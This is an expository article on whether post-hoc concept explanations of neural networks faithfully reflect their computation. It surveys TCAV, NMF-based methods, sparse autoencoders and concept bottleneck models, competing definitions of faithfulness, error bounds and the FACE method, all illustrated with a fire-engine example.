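# Faithfulness of post-hoc concept explanations of neural networks

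## How concept explanations are made

A concept explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms that people already use, such as "wheel", "fur" or "stripes". Researchers developed the technique mainly for image classifiers. A classifier uses a long series of arithmetic steps to turn pixel values into a score for each class, such as "fire engine", "police van" or "zebra". Training adjusts the constants in these steps, often millions of them, until the scores fit the labels on a large set of pictures, but the numbers computed between the pixels and the scores have no names.

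An older kind of explanation is a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on a score. It shows where those pixels are, but the viewer has to infer what about them mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed in them, then used caption-free pictures to determine whether each network relied on the image or the caption. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The paper proposed an alternative, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), and most later work on concept explanations builds on it.

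### The parts of an explanation

Every concept explanation method begins by cutting the trained network at some layer. When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a fire engine, the layers up to the cut turn the photograph into a list of numbers called its activation. The layers after the cut, called the head, turn the activation into a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final formula converts the logits into probabilities. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) describes a wide range of concept methods by writing the network as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ is the layers up to the cut and $g$ is the head.

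Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose this one has three, $a = (4.5,\ 2,\ 2)$, and that the head multiplies them by 2, 1 and 0 and adds the results. The logit for "fire engine" is then 11.

A concept direction is a vector in the space of activations that represents one concept, such as $(2, 0, 1)$ for "red" or $(0, 1, 1)$ for "wheel". A projection turns the activation into concept scores, which measure how strongly each concept is present in the photograph. An importance score then measures how much each concept matters to the output. An explanation of the fire engine could be that red has a score of 2 and added 8 to the logit, while wheel has a score of 1 and added 1.

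The choice of layer matters because early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts and objects. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) split the network just before the final weighted sum, partly because a concept then has the same weight in every picture. If the network is split earlier, the weight can change from one picture to the next.

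### Concepts from labelled examples

In TCAV, a person supplies the concept. To get a direction for "red", the person collects a set of pictures of red things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the red side, is the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues named a concept activation vector. TCAV then reports the share of a class's pictures for which the class's logit would rise if the activation moved slightly along the vector. By this measure, red was important for fire engines.

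The concept need not be one of the network's classes or training labels, and a few pictures can be enough. Thirty pictures per concept, taken from a search engine, were enough to show that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell". But the pictures define the concept, whatever a person names it. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the CEOs' suits and ties. The procedure also produces a direction for any set of pictures, including a random one. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5, the score expected of a meaningless direction.

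### Concepts discovered in the activations

Hand-picked examples limit an explanation to concepts that somebody thought of testing. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes each segment to the network's input size and computes its activation. It then groups the activations into a fixed number of clusters with k-means and drops the segments that lie far from their cluster's centre. Tyres from many fire engines would form a cluster, unlike a patch of grass from a single picture. Finally, ACE ranks the clusters with TCAV. The tyres and the police logo ranked high for police vans, and the players' jerseys outranked the ball for basketball.

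Stretching a segment and padding it with a neutral colour gives the network an input unlike anything in its training data. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. They also object that ACE discards some segments without measuring the information lost. Clustering is also limited because it assigns each segment to exactly one concept, so a segment with both red paint and a wheel must count as one or the other.

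**Non-negative matrix factorization** (NMF) allows mixtures. Stack the activations of many image crops as the rows of a matrix $A$. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, $U$ and $W$, whose product comes as close to $A$ as possible:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ holds the concept scores of one crop. Here are three crops from fire engine pictures (a painted door, a tyre, and a front corner with some of both) and two concepts:

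$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}}_{A}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{U}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{W^{\mathsf T}}
$$

The corner's activation, $(2, 2, 3)$, equals $(2, 0, 1)$ plus twice $(0, 1, 1)$. With real data the match is only approximate. The algorithm doesn't name the directions, so a person looks at the crops that score highest for a direction and decides, for example, that it stands for red paint.

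Without the ban on negative numbers, the directions $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 2)$ would rebuild $A$ just as exactly, but the tyre would then be three parts "red wheel" minus three parts "red". Because NMF can only add concepts together, it tends to find ones that look like parts of things.

For a new photograph, $W$ stays fixed and a least-squares fit finds the non-negative concept scores. The fire engine's activation $(4.5, 2, 2)$ gets a score of 2 for red and 1 for wheel, which reconstruct it as $(4, 1, 3)$. The distance between the two vectors, 1.5, is the reconstruction error. In the head, the red part yields 8 and the wheel part 1, as in the explanation above. These sum to 9, while the network's logit was 11.

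Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, applies NMF to the activation at each location in a picture, so every concept has its own heatmap. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) factorizes the activations of whole crops, averaged over position. It takes the crops from pictures that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. In one example, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and CRAFT traced the error to the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in pictures of people shovelling. When a concept makes no sense to a viewer, CRAFT factorizes the pictures that contain it again at an earlier layer, which can split the concept into clearer ones.

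K-means and principal component analysis (PCA) fit the same equation under different constraints. K-means allows only one non-zero entry in each row of $U$, while PCA requires perpendicular directions and allows negative numbers. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) set out this common form in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* and compared the three methods on ten classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, so none of them reconstructs the activations closely. PCA had a slightly lower error than NMF, but its concepts changed the most when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the pictures.

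Even when the reconstruction error is small, the concepts may also omit information the head uses, because the head may be most sensitive to the part that was lost. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore choose concepts by how accurately the head classifies from them. Their method, usually called ConceptSHAP after its importance score, passes the concept scores through a small trained network that maps them back to an activation, and feeds the result to the unchanged head. Training adjusts the concept directions and the small network together to maximise the head's accuracy. A further term in the objective pulls each direction towards its nearest image patches and pushes different directions apart, to help people recognise the concepts.

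A single direction may not capture a whole concept. Because wheels differ, a method limited to single directions can split "wheel" into many fragments. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept fill a plane or a larger subspace. MCD uses sparse subspace clustering, which groups activations that are combinations of a few others from the same group, and then uses PCA to find the main directions within each group. Whatever lies outside all the concepts goes into a remainder. With a linear head, the contributions of the concepts and the remainder sum exactly to the logit, apart from the head's constant term. In the fire engine example, the remainder would hold the missing 2, which would still not be assigned to a named concept.

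Grobrügge and colleagues' version, HU-MCD, keeps this arithmetic but finds the image regions differently. It uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, to mark the regions in 400 pictures per class. It then passes a mask through the network's layers along with the picture, removing activations that come only from outside the region, instead of stretching and padding the region as ACE does.

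**Sparse autoencoders** take discovery to a much larger scale, above all in language models, where the activation belongs to a piece of text. A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network with two steps. In the form given in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with the letters changed to match those above, the encoder computes concept scores $u$ and the decoder rebuilds the activation:

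$$u = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, u + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concept directions. Training lowers the reconstruction error while limiting how many entries of $u$ are active, so nearly every entry would be zero for the fire engine. An early version, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used a single matrix for both steps and a penalty on the sum of the scores. NMF describes a class with a few directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has many more directions than the activation has numbers. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, this surplus makes it possible to rebuild any one activation from a small selection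 of directions.

The surplus also allows many different dictionaries of directions to rebuild the same activations equally well, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. A slightly different size, sparsity setting or random starting point can produce a very different set of concepts with a similar reconstruction error, so we cannot use the error to identify the right set.

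### Concepts from another dataset or model

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models start from a list of named concepts. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) learn each concept's direction much as TCAV does, from 50 pairs of pictures, but they usually take the pictures from an annotated dataset that was not used to train the network. They can also find directions without pictures if the network being explained is the image encoder of CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and text into one shared space. The direction for "red" can then be the text encoder's output for the word "red". *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes other variants, which use a vision-language model to label the task's own pictures with concepts and learn the projection from those labels.

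Yuksekgonul and colleagues compute the score of an activation $a$ on a concept direction $c_i$ as

$$\frac{\langle a, c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

where the top is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the fire engine this gives $11/5 = 2.2$ for red and $4/2 = 2$ for wheel. The NMF fit gave 2 and 1. The photograph and the directions are the same, yet the wheel score has doubled, because the two directions overlap and this formula credits the shared part to both. A concept score depends on the projection as well as on the concept.

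A new classifier, typically a weighted sum with few non-zero weights, then learns to predict the class from the concept scores. It replaces the original head, so its weights describe the new model exactly but describe the original only to the extent that the two models are similar. Good accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random directions can compete with meaningful ones. If the concepts don't capture enough information for the task, a hybrid version adds a second predictor that uses the raw activation and recovers some of the lost accuracy.

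### The gap that "post-hoc" leaves

All these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and leave the layers before the cut unchanged. Kim and colleagues considered this an advantage because anyone can apply TCAV to a finished network. The drawback is that training rewarded the network for predicting the correct classes and never required it to compute with these concepts.

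*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart. The network must arrange its activations so that flat boundaries separate the four classes, but no single flat boundary has to separate the striped animals from the plain ones. The network may then have no direction for "stripes", although a linear classifier trained on striped and plain pictures would still return a direction.

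So for any given explanation, it is an open question whether the network itself uses the concepts, even if they can be detected accurately in its activations. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) calls accurate detection necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation. In the fire engine example, suppose that the third number in the activation tracked daylight perfectly. A linear classifier could read daylight from it without error, but the head would multiply that number by zero, so the number would not affect the output.

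Importance scores can misstate the concepts' effect even when the network does use those concepts. Red's score of 8 and wheel's score of 1 add up to 9, which leaves 2 of the network's logit of 11 unexplained. The scores are correct for the rebuilt activation, whose logit is 9. Kůr and colleagues note more generally that contributions computed in this way apply to the reconstructed prediction, which may differ from the network's original prediction.

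## What faithfulness means for a concept explanation

Researchers agree that a faithful explanation matches the computation that produced the output, but they disagree on how to test this, and an explanation can pass one test perfectly and fail another. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the mathematical definitions used in papers on interpretable machine learning. They found that researchers used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The definitions of faithfulness they collected fall into two broad families. Some measure how well one can predict the network's output from the explanation. Others measure how much the output changes when one alters whatever the explanation marks as important. Researchers who study concept explanations also test whether the concepts mean what their names suggest and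 whether the importance scores add up to the logit.

### Plausibility, interpretability and accuracy

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from faithfulness with the example of a text generator that gives reasons for a classifier's decisions. The generator is trained on reasons that people wrote, so its output tends to sound sensible, but nothing in the training makes it true of the classifier. The paper calls it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where legal consequences depend on it. This mistake is easy to make with concept explanations because they can cite the same features a person would look for, such as red paint and wheels in a fire engine. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for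 Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, add that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already believed. Choosing explanations for their clarity may therefore favour those that match people's existing beliefs.

Interpretability is how easily people can understand an explanation, and a faithful explanation can lack it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one could explain any prediction by writing out every function the network applied to the picture. That explanation would be perfectly faithful but useless to people.

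A faithful explanation can contain bad reasons. If a network recognises fire engines by the wet concrete in front of fire stations, the faithful explanation is "wet concrete", even though that is a poor cue.

Accuracy causes trouble in a second way, because it compares predictions with the labels and not with the network. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which ConceptSHAP uses to judge a set of concepts, has this form:

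$$\frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

Suppose the network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and a classifier that uses only the concept scores also gets 90 right. The completeness score is a perfect 1. But if they get different pictures wrong, they disagree on 20 of the 100, and the concepts cannot account for the network's labels on those 20.

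### Four definitions

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness as reproduction of the output. An explanation is completely faithful if a function of the explanation alone, called a surrogate, returns the network's output for every input. Anything less gets a score equal to the total disagreement:

$$\text{Faith}(E; d, s) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} d\big(f(x),\ s(E(x))\big)\, dx$$

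Here $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, $s$ is the surrogate, and $d$ measures the distance between two outputs, so lower values are better. In the fire engine example from the previous section, a surrogate that adds up the concepts' contributions outputs 9 and the network's logit is 11, so the disagreement is 2.

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal, because a neural network used as the surrogate may recover the output from a list of concepts that no reader could connect with that output. Kumar and Ahuja treat the surrogate as a stand-in for the calculation a reader does in their head. They therefore want it to be as simple as possible and to use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. They also want $d$ to count errors on all the classes, since a surrogate can predict the top class correctly and get the others wrong. Their measure, SURF, uses a plain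 weighted sum as the surrogate. However, whatever one leaves out to help the reader is likely to increase the disagreement.

Reproduction does not show that the network uses the concepts, however. If every red vehicle in the data also carries a ladder, and the network looks only at ladders, a surrogate could reproduce its output from redness. The causal definition is meant to exclude such cases by asking what happens when the concept changes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

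$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

where $I$ is a picture and $do$ means setting the concept by intervention instead of merely looking for pictures that have it. One would paint the vehicles red, paint them some other colour, and subtract the average outputs. If the network looks only at ladders, the difference is zero. An explanation is faithful in the causal sense to the extent that its importance scores match such effects.

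A looser definition requires only that when a method ranks one concept above another, the first has the larger effect. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) calls such a method order-faithful and treats this property as necessary for faithfulness. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, reports both how far a method's estimated effects are from the true effects and how well the method preserves their order. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the causal definition to the explanations that language models write of their own answers. It correlates each concept's effect on the answer with how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a cause.

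One can also intervene on the activation and leave the picture alone. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, do this by finding the nearest activation in which the concept's score is zero. For a concept direction $v$ that gives

$$a' = a - \frac{\langle v, a \rangle}{\langle v, v \rangle}\, v$$

Applying this to "wheel" in the fire engine example turns the activation $(4.5, 2, 2)$ into $(4.5, 0, 0)$. The logit falls from 11 to 9, so wheel has an effect of 2, although its importance score was 1. If we had subtracted only the amount of wheel that non-negative matrix factorization found, the logit would have fallen by exactly 1. Both are reasonable ways to remove the concept, but the explanation is faithful only under the second.

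Interventions on pictures raise a similar problem, because someone who makes a face older must decide whether the hair should turn grey as well. Bjøru and colleagues, who tested their framework on photographs of faces, answer such questions with an explicit causal model of how the concepts affect one another. Their importance score is the probability that adding a concept would have produced the output, given that the concept and the output were both absent. A reader who assumes a different causal model will misread the score.

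Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" for something else. Their definition applies to the projection, the step that turns an activation into concept scores. With $h(x)$ for the activation, $c$ for the true concept labels and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of error, a projection $\pi_\theta$ is faithful if its constants $\theta$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, c) \sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(h(x)),\, c)\big]$$

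The error is averaged over the task's pictures. If those are pictures of vehicles, a direction for "red" learned from pictures of flowers and curtains is judged by how well its scores track redness in the vehicle pictures. The definition requires the lowest achievable error, which may still be high, so even if the activations barely encode a concept, the best available projection counts as faithful.

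This definition covers the concept's meaning but not whether the network uses the concept. The previous section's projection for daylight is faithful in Schmalwasser and colleagues' sense, even though the head doesn't use the projection's value and changing that value has no causal effect. Conversely, a direction labelled "wheel" might actually respond to round headlamps. Its importance score could still be correct for that direction, but the label would give readers a false belief about the network.

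The remaining definition requires the concepts' contributions to sum to the logit. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build an image classifier with this property. For one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the logit, and all the concepts together account for all of it. An exact sum is easy to get on its own. One could split the fire engine's logit of 11 into 5.5 for red and 5.5 for wheel, or credit all of it to daylight. The sum is meaningful in FaCT because the model computes its logits only from the concept scores. The contributions are therefore terms in the actual calculation, which a post-hoc explanation does not guarantee.

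### Wrong concepts and wrong scores

Kůr and colleagues relate reproduction to summation in two inequalities. Their results cover any method that can rebuild an activation from its concept scores, which includes k-means, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders. The results don't apply to TCAV, which detects concepts without rebuilding activations.

If a network's activation for a picture is $(10, 1)$, and its head multiplies the second number by 5 and ignores the first, the logit is 5. An explanation with a single concept, whose direction lies along the first axis, gives a concept score of 10 and a reconstructed activation of $(10, 0)$. The reconstruction keeps 100 of the activation's squared length of $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$, or 99%. This is excellent by the usual standards of reconstruction, but the logit of the reconstructed activation is 0 because the head uses only the second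 number, which the reconstruction lost.

How much damage a given reconstruction error can do depends on the head. Its Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the activation, which is 5 in this example. With $g$ for the head, $a$ for the activation and $\hat{a}$ for its rebuilding, every picture satisfies

$$\lvert g(a) - g(\hat{a}) \rvert \;\le\; L\, \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert$$

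The left side is the gap between the network's original output and its output on the rebuilt activation. Squaring both sides, averaging over the pictures and taking the square root turns the left side into the fidelity error and the right side into $L$ times the reconstruction error. For the single picture above, the two sides are equal ($5 = 5 \times 1$).

Perhaps the information is still in the concept scores and the original head just can't read it from the rebuilt activation. Kůr and colleagues therefore define the model completeness error as the smallest error that any function whatever could make when predicting the network's output from the concept scores. Rebuilding the activation and applying the original head is one such function, so the best one can do no worse. This gives the first result:

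$$\text{model completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

Whether the first two quantities differ depends on how the two numbers are related across pictures. If the second number is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the first number is, the concept score doesn't help predict the logit. The best prediction is then 0, and all three quantities equal 5. If the second number is always a tenth of the first, the logit is exactly half the concept score. The model completeness error is then zero, but the fidelity error for the original picture is still 5. The concept set is complete even though the head does not use the number that the concept measures. Completeness in this sense means that the concept scores carry enough information to recover the output, possibly through a correlation that the network does not use.

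The second result brings in the importance scores. Attribution completeness means that these scores, plus a baseline for an activation with no concepts in it, sum to the network's output. The attribution error is the shortfall, again as a root mean square over the pictures. To get from the output to the sum, one can go by way of the output on the rebuilt activation:

$$f(x) - \text{sum} \;=\; \big(f(x) - g(\hat{a})\big) + \big(g(\hat{a}) - \text{sum}\big)$$

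The average size of the first bracket is the fidelity error, and that of the second is the additivity error. A total can't be larger than the sizes of its parts added together, so

$$\text{attribution error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}$$

This bound is useful because it distinguishes two kinds of failure. For the fire engine, the scores of 8 and 1 sum to exactly what the rebuilt activation gave, so the whole shortfall of 2 is fidelity error. Improving this explanation would require better concepts, since the scores already account for everything the present ones preserve.

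Now suppose that the concepts rebuild the activation exactly, but the head adds 9 only when red and wheel occur together. Removing either concept lowers the output by 9, so a method that scores concepts by removal gives each a score of 9, for a total of 18. The additivity error of 9 comes entirely from the scoring, not from the concept set. When the head and the rebuilding step both consist of weighted sums plus constants, the additivity error is zero for the three scoring rules that Kůr and colleagues study. For other heads, they bound the error by how sharply the head curves.

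A low additivity error is weak evidence about any single score, though. If the fire engine's scores were swapped, so that red got 1 and wheel got 8, the sum would still be 9.

Kůr and colleagues measured how close real explanations come to these limits. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and five ways of finding concepts, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of $L$ times the reconstruction error, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth. The concepts mostly lost information in directions to which the head is not very sensitive, so the $(10, 1)$ network is a worst case rather than a typical one. The errors were still large. For the four methods that rebuild activations by weighted sums, the additivity error vanished, but the logit of the predicted class was off by about 6. Replacing the head with a newly trained one reduced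 the fidelity error by at most about 9%. Nearly all of the error at this layer therefore came from the concept sets, which seem to have lost the information rather than just made it unusable by the original head.

### Exact reconstruction with the wrong units

All these errors can be zero when the concepts are not the units in which the network computes. Go back to the activation $(10, 1)$ and describe it with two concept directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Since

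$$(10, 1) = 5.5 \times (1, 1) + 4.5 \times (1, -1)$$

the reconstruction is exact. The first concept contributes 27.5 to the logit and the second −22.5, which sum to 5 as they should. A reader would conclude that two powerful influences nearly cancelled out. But the head has only one input that matters, the second number, and it contributed 5. Concepts along the two axes would have shown this, with contributions of 0 and 5. Both descriptions have zero error in every term of both inequalities.

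Intervening on the activation would not reveal the problem either, because subtracting $5.5 \times (1, 1)$ lowers the logit by 27.5, as stated. To detect the problem, one would need to know more about the network, such as whether any picture produces the resulting activation, $(4.5, -4.5)$.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if all the activations lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ randomly chosen directions are enough to reconstruct every activation exactly, and $m$ may be much smaller than the number of entries in the activation. A set of meaningless concepts can therefore have zero reconstruction error, and so zero fidelity error and zero model completeness error. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees concern outputs, and that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

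Some researchers think that matching a network's outputs with meaningful concepts is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate results to closely match the network's activations at every layer. This assumes that there is a fact about which steps a network takes, beyond its outputs, and they argue that there is. Someone who doubts it could still use the definitions based on outputs and interventions, but would have no grounds for preferring one exact description of $(10, 1)$ to the other.

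*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates the difference in a case small enough to check. It studies transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so they replace the layer's computation instead of describing its activation. The layer takes the absolute value of each number it receives, which two simple units per number can do. Transcoders normally found this solution. But when one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder added a unit that recognised this input and produced the memorised answer directly. The layer itself has no such unit. Training rewarded the transcoder for keeping few units active, and one memorised answer needs fewer active units than three separate calculations. Olah describes the result as preliminary. Adding a training penalty for responding differently from the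 layer to small changes in the input essentially removed the memorised answer in this toy case.

According to Olah, a sparse autoencoder that only describes an activation doesn't misrepresent what the activation contains, though its concepts may be awkward for understanding the computation. An importance score is riskier because it is a claim about the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in transcoders that span several layers. In a toy model built from logical operations, where the true computation was known, these transcoders could replace a chain of dependent steps with a sum of single steps. The replacement matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps.

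## Discovered concepts that the model does not use

K-means, non-negative matrix factorization and standard sparse autoencoders find concept directions that compactly describe the activations of one layer, without using the network's head. If someone kept the early layers and replaced the head, these methods would return the same concepts, even if the new head used the activations in an entirely different way.

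This fact is the first premise of an argument against interpreting activations in isolation. The second is that activations carry structure from the data. Each activation is computed from an input, and photographs and sentences contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use. Training rewards correct outputs but does little to remove the other regularities, so many of them remain in the activations even though later layers don't use them. A method that looks for structure without examining the later layers can't distinguish the structure they use from the rest, so it may return features that are present in the activations but that the model doesn't use.

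One can define the features of the activations as the directions that describe the activations in the fewest bits, and the features of the model as the directions that give the simplest diagram of how earlier parts of the network affect later ones. These two sets of directions are not guaranteed to be the same.

### Structure that later layers ignore

Suppose a network receives a vehicle's length and weight and uses them in two separate calculations. In the data, weight rises with length along a curve, so the activations also lie on a curve, even though no step in the network depends on that relation. A sparse autoencoder could give each stretch of the curve its own direction, and a person might label one of these directions "van". The label would describe the data well, but the network never sorts vehicles into such groups.

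One way to filter out unused concepts is to change each concept score, run the head, and discard any concept that leaves the output unchanged. In the fire engine example, this would discard the daylight direction, because the head multiplies it by zero. It would keep "van", because moving an activation along that direction changes length and weight, which both affect the output. Passing the test therefore shows that a direction overlaps with something the network uses, but not that the direction is one of the network's own units.

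Fitting several layers at once uses more information about the network, but it doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the next layer only rotates the activations, the curve keeps its shape, and the method can find the same stretches in both layers.

Networks also create unused structure of their own. Suppose ten units each compute a bent line from a number $x$, and the next layer adds up their outputs with fixed weights to approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation. The other nine dimensions are by-products, and nothing in the objective of principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder favors the useful direction. In this small case, one could read the direction off the next layer's weights, but that becomes much harder when a layer performs thousands of these calculations on overlapping sets of units.

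### A dictionary that divides the activations differently

A network may use the structure that a method has found but divide it up differently. For example, a sparse autoencoder might use 500 directions to cover a curve that winds through ten dimensions, with each direction active on a short segment. The network might use 100 directions, most covering long stretches and a few making fine distinctions where a small difference changes the output. Few directions in the two dictionaries would match, even though both describe the same curve, and finding where the fine distinctions belong requires examining the later layers.

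Some researchers consider this harmless because people want concepts they can understand, and describing a computation at several levels of detail can be useful. If "van" is a readable concept, one can trace its effects through the later layers regardless of which units the network uses.

The raw numbers in an activation reproduce it perfectly, which a sparse autoencoder does not, and every unit the network uses is some combination of them. They still don't explain the network, because the task is to work out which combinations matter. So a dictionary of concepts doesn't count as an explanation just because it reproduces the activation and its units can be combined into the ones the network uses. A readable dictionary is still more useful than a list of unnamed numbers. But if the network doesn't use the dictionary's units, their importance scores describe the effects of those units, not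 steps in the computation.

### Combinations in place of parts

Suppose every picture shows a car or a van, in red or white, and the network's later layers use colour and body type in separate calculations. The network's concepts are then "red", "white", "car" and "van", and each picture contains two of them. A sparse autoencoder could learn "red car", "red van", "white car" and "white van" instead, because its training favours having few concepts active at once and each picture contains only one of these combinations. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the network has a detector for red vans.

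The effects of "red car" and "red van" taken together should show the effect of "red", because the two combinations cover every red vehicle. But the reader has to know which combinations to group, and ten attributes with two values each would produce 1,024 combinations, compared with only 20 parts.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three body types were active at once, a dictionary of combinations would need nine active directions and a dictionary of parts only six, so a well-tuned autoencoder would learn the parts. Proponents of the argument accept this, but they point out that the network could be using the combinations even then. The right dictionary depends on what the later layers use, which the number of active directions doesn't measure.

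This argument shows that discovery methods can fail, but not how often. Its proponents don't consider it decisive, and their critics reply that a layer's activations are still a good place to start, since they contain the information that later layers need.

### Adding the output to the search

A dictionary has a limited number of directions, so each one used for structure that the head ignores leaves fewer for the structure it uses. One can check for such losses by giving the head the rebuilt activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) did this with ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using only pictures the network had classified correctly. When the head received the activations that CRAFT had rebuilt from 25 concepts per class, it labelled only 40% of the "train" pictures correctly. For the dog breed "English springer", the labels stayed correct but the probabilities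 shifted considerably.

FACE is their modification of non-negative matrix factorization. It adds a second term to the quantity that the factorization minimises:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ holds the class probabilities from the original activation, $q$ holds those from the rebuilt one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and grows as they differ more. If the network originally gives "fire engine" 0.9 and "police van" 0.1, and the rebuilt activation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the label is unchanged but the divergence is 0.23.

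The results for ResNet-34 on three collections of pictures show how poorly reconstruction error predicts agreement on the output:

| Method | ImageNet: reconstruction error | ImageNet: KL | COCO: reconstruction error | COCO: KL | CelebA: reconstruction error | CelebA: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.148 | 0.212 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.498 | 0.110 |
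| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.021 |

ICE reconstructed the activations most accurately on every dataset, yet it had the highest divergence on ImageNet and on CelebA, a dataset of faces. This fits the inequalities of Kůr and colleagues, in which the bound on the change in the output is proportional to the head's sensitivity, so even a small reconstruction error can allow a large change if the head is sensitive enough.

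A known result, Pinsker's inequality, turns the divergence into a guarantee about the probabilities:

$$\sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert \;\le\; \sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)}$$

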